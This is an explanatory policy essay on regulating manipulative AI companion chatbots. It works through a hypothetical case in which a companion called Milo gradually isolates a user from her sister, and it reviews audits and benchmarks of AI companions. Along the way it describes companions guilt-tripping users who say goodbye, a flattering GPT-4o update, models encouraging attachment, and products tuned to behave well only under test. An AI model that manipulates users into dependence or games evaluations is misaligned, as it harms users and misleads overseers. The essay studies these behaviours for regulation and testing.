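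The standard should also require companies to check long conversations. According to McGlynn and colleagues, Replika has said its safety training worked "reasonably well in short contexts". OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

### Fault without a guilty mind

A company's intention is a poor test of whether its product is manipulative. Teo and colleagues point out that rules on dark patterns assume a company acted deliberately, but a chatbot can manipulate users without anyone planning it.

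Whether a chatbot company is liable can depend on the kind of fault the standard requires. McGlynn and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, which OpenAI had not intended. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but other tests generally looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. A prosecutor who had to prove intent would have no case, and one who had to prove knowledge would have little evidence besides the testers' remark. Under a test of reasonable care, a court could ask why OpenAI had released the update without a specific test for flattery.

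English law already has corporate offences of roughly this kind. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery unless it had adequate procedures against it, and Parliament has since created similar offences for fraud and the facilitation of tax evasion. These offences do not require proof that the company, or its software, had a guilty mind.

American legislators have less freedom, because the First Amendment may protect what a chatbot says. Courts have not settled the question. If it does, a law that stops chatbots from discouraging contact with relatives regulates speech because of its content, and the state would normally need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies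 didn't show that the games caused harm. There is even less evidence that isolating remarks cause harm, because nobody has measured their effect.

The fault standard matters there too. Counterman v. Colorado (2023) concerned a man convicted of stalking after he sent a musician hundreds of Facebook messages. The Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness before it punishes someone for threats. Milo made no threats, so the decision doesn't cover Hannah's case, but it suggests that punishing a company for its chatbot's words on the basis of negligence alone would be risky. A law that regulated what the app does, such as sending notifications after a user has turned them off, would be safer than one that regulated what Milo said about Ruth.

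### A duty in place of a relationship

A drafter could replace the requirement of a personal relationship with a duty on the company. Columbia law professor Clare Huntington says in the university's *The Law of Attachment* that people feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company".

The drafter still has to say which companies owe the duty. According to Fraser and colleagues, New York's first companion law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research, which leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT is covered. California exempts systems "used only for" such purposes. California's wording is better because most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants.

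### Fiction and therapy

A user who asks for a story about a possessive vampire should be able to have one. A defence for requested fiction should cover what the user asked for, until she asks the chatbot to stop. It shouldn't cover using the story to influence her real life. The defence would therefore apply when the vampire forbids the heroine to visit the village, but not when he advises the user against phoning her sister.

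Courts would sometimes struggle to draw that line. McGlynn and colleagues note that a distressed message may be part of the role-play or a sign that the user needs help. The request should also have to come from the user who complains of harm, so that a stranger's decision to write a jealous character doesn't count as the user's consent. Hannah didn't ask for a story, so Milo's company could not use this defence.

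A therapeutic defence is harder to confine. A therapist might well advise Hannah to wait until she felt stronger before a difficult conversation, and a mental health app might have good reason to ask her to return every day. But if good intentions were enough, any companion app could claim the defence. In a short piece published by the American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U, 2026), Huntington notes that mental health experts need training and a licence, and argues that companions marketed for therapy should face the same gatekeeping. Only a provider that had passed such a check should be able to use the defence, and it should have to justify the particular behaviour. A daily check-in would be easy to justify, but advice to put off telling a sister about low mood would be hard to justify unless the app also directed the user to someone else.

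### Can Hannah detach?

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington rejects the idea that relationships are too private for the law. Family law already supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive ones, often by correcting an imbalance of power. She wants lawmakers to correct the imbalance between technology companies and their users too, without treating chatbots as spouses. Columbia University lists three questions regulators might ask under this approach: whether users can detach, whether they know the empathy is synthetic, and whether there are safeguards against overreliance and coercive intimacy.

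Hannah knows that Milo is software, and suppose she can cancel in two taps. She would still lose eight weeks of confidences, and she doesn't want to go. A regulator that looked only at the cancel button would pass almost every app, but it shouldn't count the sadness of leaving either, because the best companions would then fail. It would be more useful to ask whether the company has made leaving harder than it needs to be. By that standard Milo raises little concern so far, since it has done little worse than sigh at bedtime.

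The question about safeguards suits Hannah's case better. The company should have had a way to notice that a user was withdrawing from other people while its companion encouraged her to stay in. Huntington accepts that family law may not be a perfect match. One limit is that it offers most to people who want to leave or who have someone to intervene for them, and Hannah has told Ruth less and less.

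### A duty of care without a fixed list

Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty on companion providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They think existing laws focus too much on specific risks and too little on the power companies gain from intimacy. The duty would add to specific rules, and a company could not satisfy it just by completing a checklist.

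This proposal covers Hannah's case most easily because it doesn't depend on any one message. It also allows a mild response, as Fraser and colleagues suggest adjusting a chatbot's tone or pacing before blocking anything. In week four, for example, Milo could have told her to go to choir for an hour and report back on what they sang.

Companies would object that they couldn't know in advance what the duty required. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) warns that states may restrict companions before the technology reaches its potential, and a vague duty would add to that worry. Fraser and colleagues expect pressure to define the duty in detail. They say such pressure turned Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms into a set of fairly specific rules, and that companies that follow those rules are protected from liability. They propose that regulators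 and industry develop guidance together, and that legal concepts such as reasonableness limit the duty.

That is only a partial answer, since a small company can't plan for a duty that will only be defined in court. A company that follows the regulator's published guidance should be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The regulator could rebut that presumption by showing that the company knew the guidance wasn't working for its product. For a new kind of pattern, the first sanction should be an order to fix it rather than a fine.

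The phrase "best interests" raises a different objection. Hannah is an adult, she says she is happy, and she may never have liked the choir. Fraser and colleagues write that these relationships aren't inherently pathological and often complement human ones. According to Huntington, New York's Office for the Aging gives older people free AI companions, so the state apparently thinks some adults benefit from them. A company that studied Hannah's private messages to decide how she should spend her evenings would also exercise a good deal of control over her.

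The duty should therefore restrict the company's behaviour, not Hannah's. She should be free to talk to Milo for six hours a night and to switch off any reminder to take a break, but the company should not be allowed to let Milo keep discouraging her from seeing people or asking for help. The paternalism objection is weaker against such a rule, because removing pressure leaves her with more choice. It would be strong against a limit on adults' hours or a ban on companions that say they care.

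### The offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues have drafted a new crime for England and Wales. Anyone who creates, supplies or makes available a chatbot would commit an offence if its deployment was dangerous. Deployment would be dangerous if there was a substantial risk that the chatbot would generate either content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user, or certain other content, such as sexual deepfakes. It would be a defence to have taken all reasonable steps. A court could consider testing before release, the company's policies and how it enforced them, gradual release, age checks and what it did to fix problems afterwards.

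Hannah has not suffered serious psychological harm, but a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that she had, because the draft's test is the risk of harm. Her chats would be evidence of how the product behaves. The draft doesn't make clear whether "content" can mean many individually harmless messages taken together. Adding "alone or in combination" would settle this.

The phrase "a user" causes a bigger problem. If a companion has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each user, a service with a million users has about a 63% chance of seriously harming at least one. Under a literal reading of the draft, almost any popular chatbot could count as dangerous, including one that helps far more people than it hurts, and nearly every case would then depend on the defence.

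It therefore matters who has to prove the defence, and McGlynn and colleagues are inconsistent on this. In their explanation, the company need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Under the draft clause, the company must "prove" it, which would normally put the whole burden on the company. The explanation's version is better for an offence that carries up to five years in prison. They offer the draft to start a debate, and both problems are easy enough to fix.

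### What would count as harm

Teo and colleagues call for a theory of harm, which would have to explain what is harmful, for whom and in which contexts, but they don't propose a rule that a court could apply to Hannah. Without such a theory, a regulator can establish that Hannah sees less of her sister but not whether that is an injury or just a change in how she lives.

Their idea that vulnerability can emerge during a relationship is still useful. In week one Hannah did not belong to a group that the law specially protects, such as children. By week eight the company holds her confidences, and she turns to Milo first when she feels low. A standard could require more of a company as a user's reliance grows, so a remark that was acceptable in week one might need more care in week eight. Teo and colleagues give raising subscription prices as an example of how providers might exploit intimacy,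 and a standard could also stop the company from raising Hannah's price once she depends on Milo.

### Remedies

Design bans work best when an outsider can tell whether a company has complied. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, would prohibit undisclosed promotion within affectionate conversations. He argues that the economic damage from one such message looks trivial but becomes serious at scale. If a takeaway company had paid for Milo to recommend it for the evening in, such a ban would apply without proof of harm or a pattern. It would not cover Milo's other messages. A ban on showing affection would cover more messages, but it would also take away what Hannah is paying for.

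Exit rights are less intrusive and, in the United States, easier to defend, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. Hannah should be able to cancel without Milo urging her to stay, download her conversations and have the company delete its copy. Users also need protection when a company shuts down its app. Figueroa mentions women in China who were distressed when an app providing their AI boyfriends closed abruptly in 2023. For similar reasons, Fraser and colleagues want providers to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

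Damages suit people who have suffered a loss. McGlynn and colleagues' draft would let victims claim for anxiety as well as financial loss, which would help users who are distressed but not ill. Hannah has little to claim for, and a lawsuit would cost her far more than she could win. McGlynn and colleagues also recommend a regulator that could hear individual complaints and award compensation, which is much more realistic for someone who wants a modest sum and a change to the app.

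Criminal penalties should be reserved for companies, and people running them, who know their product is seriously harming users and don't change it. On the facts as first told, nobody at Milo's company deserves prosecution. If an audit found the same pattern in thousands of accounts, a regulator should order the company to change how Milo responds when users mention their friends and families. Ignoring that order could be a crime, and it would be much easier to prove than an intention to control Hannah.

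## How to test a product for a harmful pattern

A regulator needs evidence that Milo treats other users as it treated Hannah before it can order Milo's company to change the product. The usual safeguard is a filter that checks each reply and blocks any in a forbidden category. Such a filter would probably have passed all five of Milo's messages.

One reason is that most filters are designed to detect other things. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested three widely available filters on conversations with AI companions, scoring them from 0 to 100 on how well they found harm without raising false alarms. Even when their instructions defined companion-specific harms, all three scored 0 on manipulation, and the best scored 23 on control.

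A better filter would still have no record of earlier messages. The message "Maybe wait until you feel stronger" doesn't show that Milo had already cast doubt on Hannah's sister and talked Hannah out of choir.

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also often focus on a model's first reply. *INTIMA* (2025) tests companionship behaviour with single prompts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) scores 26 models mainly on their reply to a user's first message, although it adds 229 conversations in which the first violation comes later. Among the seven-turn dialogues that went wrong in Liao and colleagues' study (a turn is one message and its reply), only 16% did so at the first reply.

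Four methods can look further than one reply:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a set moment | Test accounts and a fixed cue, such as a goodbye | The share of replies that use a tactic | Anyone who can open accounts |
| Long simulated conversations | A language model that plays a user | Scores for the replies as the conversation develops | Anyone with access to the product or model |
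| Donated chat histories | Conversations that users choose to share | Real examples and rough counts | Researchers with users' consent |
| Provider's records | Every conversation, with times and notifications | Rates across all users and changes in one user's chats | The provider, or anyone it must admit |

### Two hundred goodbyes

The Harvard farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues is the easiest method for a regulator to copy. The two people who classified the answers agreed almost perfectly, so a company could not easily dismiss the results as subjective.

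On Replika, 62 of 200 answers to goodbyes (31%) were manipulative. Another 200 goodbyes would probably give a slightly different figure by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of such samples. Replika's range is about 25% to 38%, so a regulator could be confident that the app pressured more than a fifth of testers who said goodbye. The regulator could not say that Replika was worse than Character.AI, where 53 of 200 answers were manipulative and the range is about 21% to 33%.

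None of Flourish's 200 replies to goodbyes was manipulative, but its true rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1.5%, a test of 200 goodbyes would find no manipulative replies about one time in 20. At that rate, an app that handled a million goodbyes a month would send 15,000 manipulative replies. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 goodbyes with no manipulative replies.

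These calculations account only for chance. They assume that new accounts get the same treatment as old ones and that the answers are independent, which is doubtful if several come from the same character. An audit also finds only what the tester looks for, so a goodbye audit might have caught Milo's sigh at bedtime, but not its remarks about Ruth. Testers could find those with other cues, such as "My sister thinks I talk to you too much" or "I'm thinking of cancelling."

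### Simulated users

For longer conversations, researchers usually have one language model play the user and another score the replies. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) ran 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight general-purpose models that were free to use in April 2026. One invented user, Ray, is a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In some conversations he gradually treats the chatbot as a person, grows attached to it, hands it his decisions, or does all three. In the control conversations he does none of these, so the researchers could separate the effect of his escalation from the model's usual behavior.

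The scores ran from 0 for a reply that kept a boundary to 3 for one that actively encouraged the user's attachment. When users escalated in all three ways, every model except Anthropic's two Claude models encouraged attachment significantly more than in the control conversations, making six of the eight. By the 12th turn, the two Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash averaged above 1.5 and the Claude models below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that he had become "a permanent part of my understanding".

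The main judge was itself a Claude model, so Singh and colleagues had a GPT model score everything again. The GPT model ranked the eight models in almost the same order. But in 10 of the 24 comparisons that tested one kind of escalation at a time, the two judges' scores led to different conclusions about whether the escalation had made a model significantly more encouraging. The Claude judge gave 52% of replies a zero, and the GPT judge only 9%. If a law set a maximum score, whether a product passed could therefore depend on which judge the tester used. Comparing products with one another would be safer, but the best of a bad group would then look acceptable.

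Liao and colleagues tested ten models playing companion characters, with a simulated user who probed for a particular harm. On average, harm occurred in 9.8% of one-turn dialogues and 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues. A longer dialogue has more replies that can be harmful, so the increase doesn't show that the replies got worse. If each reply had independently carried the same risk as the reply in a one-turn dialogue, harm would have occurred in more than 40% of the seven-turn dialogues. Because the judge had to cite the turns where the harm occurred, the test is better at finding harmful replies late in a dialogue than replies that are harmless individually but harmful together.

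The most ambitious simulation, *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran 432 relationships between six models and simulated children, teenagers and young adults for 30 days, with up to seven turns a day and memories that carried over. The models did worst at encouraging young adults' independence (1.92 out of 4) and their ties to other people (2.06). The paper concludes that short tests overestimate safety and that a stable estimate takes about 20 days, or 140 turns. Its main evidence is that the average score in roughly half the relationships was lower on day 30 than on day 1. This is weak evidence of decline, because scores that merely fluctuated around a constant level would produce about the same result.

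A simulated user also has to react as a person would. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulator sends brief messages with varied typing and reveals things gradually, but still steers towards planned probes. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained their simulator partly on real conversations in *CompanionBench*. The simulated user confides more only when the chatbot earns it, and withdraws if the chatbot judges, lectures or rushes her. They tested 28 chatbots over 20 turns, and those built for role-play ranked near the bottom. But the benchmark measures the quality of support, so a companion could score well and still beg users not to leave.

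Most of these projects test a model rather than the app people download, which has its own instructions, memory and notifications. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika itself by automating a web browser, because most companion apps offer no programming access. The nine simulated users had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or identified as incels. Each first spent 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, so that the test would not measure only how Replika treats strangers. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, mostly because they went along with something dangerous the user had said. A separate program classified 40% of the replies as expressing curiosity. A companion that keeps asking friendly questions gives the user a reason to keep answering, though no filter would block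 such a question.

All these simulations measure how the chatbot behaves, but they cannot show how it affects anyone's life, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation.

### What donated chats can train

Donated chat histories come from people who have lives outside the chat, but donors may not be typical, and they decide what to share. In the survey that supplied Nguyen and colleagues with their conversations, only 167 of the 303 participants agreed to donate, and 37 of those sent only screenshots. Reddit posts are easier to collect but probably less typical, since people tend to post what is striking. *AICompanionBench* (2026) uses Replika conversations from Reddit, and its AI judge assigns each excerpt a single category. An excerpt in which the companion both manipulates and controls the user can therefore count as only one of the two.

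Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether software could do the work of their human readers. They instructed three openly available language models to look for each of their 14 reliance behaviours, and ran the models on their own machines to keep the chats private. The models read each message with up to five turns on either side. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard for satisfactory detection. The models missed every case in which a user said she had no need to talk to other people or returned compulsively. There were only six such messages, and compulsive return is easier to recognise from when someone opens the app than from what she writes.

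The results are probably optimistic. For each behaviour, the researchers report the best of many set-ups, which they chose using the same conversations they used for scoring. They also built the test samples so that one turn in five showed the behaviour, which let them compare common behaviours with rare ones. They warn that the results are not a guide to how precise the detectors would be in real use.

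A case against a provider also needs evidence of how its chatbot behaves. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors at Microsoft for eight behaviours in chatbots' replies. These include asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake and presenting the chatbot as better than human company. A program that needs little computing power screens every reply, and a language model checks only those that look suspicious. The system was tested on replies that people had labelled. Averaged across the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases. The test set contained far more of these behaviours than ordinary conversations do.

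### Rare remarks and false alarms

In 16 of the 12,726 turns in Nguyen and colleagues' collection, users claimed that the chatbot alone could meet their needs. Suppose a very good detector finds 95% of such claims and wrongly flags only 1% of other turns. It would find about 15 of the 16 claims but also flag about 127 turns without one, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

If one turn in five contained such a claim, as in the test samples, 96% of the same detector's flags would be right. The detector is no worse in real use, but fewer of its flags are right because harmless turns outnumber the claims by almost 800 to one.

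Waiting for several flags before acting removes many of these errors and suits a standard that concerns patterns. The table shows how likely a conversation of 100 harmless turns is to reach each threshold if the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each turn.

| Flags required | Chance that a harmless conversation reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% |
| At least 3 | 8% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% |

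The five-flag threshold would miss few cases if the behaviour were frequent. A chatbot that made five isolating remarks in 100 turns would reach five flags about 90% of the time. But the threshold would also wrongly pick out more than 3,000 of every million harmless conversations.

The threshold must also account for the number of messages. Milo sent Hannah about 2,000, and at the same error rate a harmless companion would get about 20 false flags. Hannah's five real flags would be hard to tell apart from that many false ones. Checking only the messages about friends, family and plans to go out would help. If there were 40 of these, a harmless companion would get fewer than one false flag on average, so five would stand out.

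All these figures assume that errors are independent, so that a false flag on one turn doesn't make another more likely. But a detector that wrongly flags a user's dry humour once will probably do so again. In an extreme case, it might wrongly flag every turn in one of every hundred harmless conversations and make no errors in the rest. Its error rate would still be 1% of turns, but 1% of harmless conversations would reach five flags instead of 0.3%, and raising the threshold to 50 wouldn't reduce that share.

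Role-play is a likely source of repeated errors. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their detectors to the Replika conversations from Reddit, the language model flagged 27% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of the flagged replies contained stage directions, such as a character taking the user's hand. The model may have mistaken fiction for a literal claim. If so, a user who role-plays every night would trigger the same error repeatedly.

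Real pressure may also come in clusters. Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a set of long conversations that contained behaviour linked to delusions. After one reply was flagged for reinforcing attachment, the next was 7.3 times as likely as usual to get the same flag. One plea may tend to lead to another, some conversations may be full of pleas, or the detector may keep making the same mistake. When people checked flags from a smaller sample of the same research, 97% were correct, so repeated error is probably not the main explanation. A provider should still measure how often different kinds of harmless conversations cross its threshold, because it can't work this out from the error rate for single turns.

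### Who reads the chats

The provider's records are the best source for most of this testing. They cover every user, including those who would never donate a chat, and they show when someone started logging on at three in the morning. They could also show whether a change to the model made isolating remarks more common. But they contain little about users' lives offline, and the provider has an interest in choosing definitions that make the figures look good.

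Providers, outside testers and regulators should divide the work. Providers should monitor continuously, because only they can. Outside testers should run audits and simulations from ordinary accounts, without telling the provider which accounts are theirs. A regulator should be able to draw a random sample of conversations and have its own readers check the provider's count. If outsiders found pleas in 30% of goodbyes and the provider reported 2%, the regulator would know which records to ask for. California's independent auditors, who start work in 2029, will need this kind of access to check more than paperwork.

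This method intrudes on people's privacy because a person or program reads their conversations about marriages, illnesses and sexual fantasies. The conversations also contain secrets about partners and relatives who never agreed to have them read. False alarms add to the intrusion. If staff reviewed every flag in the example above, they would read about 127 innocent passages to find 15 relevant ones.

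Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring could become surveillance, especially if companies keep the results as user profiles or reuse them to increase engagement. The results would show a company which users depend most on their companions, and those users are also the least likely to cancel after a price rise. A law that requires monitoring should therefore forbid any commercial use of the results.

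Akpinar and colleagues propose analysing only the chatbot's replies, avoiding routine human review, and encrypting the results and deleting them once they are no longer needed. These measures help protect users' privacy, but less than they might seem to, because a reply such as "I'm sorry he left you" reveals much of what the user said. They also say that nobody should use the flags to judge individual users. This hardly limits a regulator that wants to judge the product, because it needs to know how often Milo discourages contact with relatives, not that Hannah is one of the users.

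Helping a particular user does mean singling her out, and a mistake can do harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a false alarm may disrupt a relationship that someone finds supportive, and they argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. A few flags might justify having the companion ask what Hannah thinks before it offers advice, but they would not justify cutting off her access or contacting her sister.

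### Products that learn the test

Once a test has consequences, providers will train their products to pass it. This is welcome if the product improves in general, but a company could also train its chatbot to reply politely to "I think I'll log off now" while still pleading with users to stay when they phrase it differently. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that cut their emissions only when the software detected a test.

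A product can also fit a test too closely without anyone cheating. Liao and colleagues trained a filter on failures from their own benchmark, and it scored 68 out of 100 on new examples from that benchmark but only 42 on the Replika conversations from Reddit. Publishing the questions makes the problem worse. Four of the 26 models in *EUDAIMONIA* came out in September 2026, four months after its opening questions became public. There is no evidence that their developers trained on the questions, but the scores can't rule it out.

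Regulators should publish the behaviour they are testing for and how they score it, but keep the exact wording of the tests secret and change it often. They should also vary the account age, the character and the timing of each test. Otherwise, a company could remove guilt from its goodbyes and put the same plea in a notification the next morning. The best check is to compare the test results with a sample of real conversations from the same weeks. If a companion says a cheerful good night to every tester but pleads with one in five real users to stay, the company has changed the product's behaviour only in tests.
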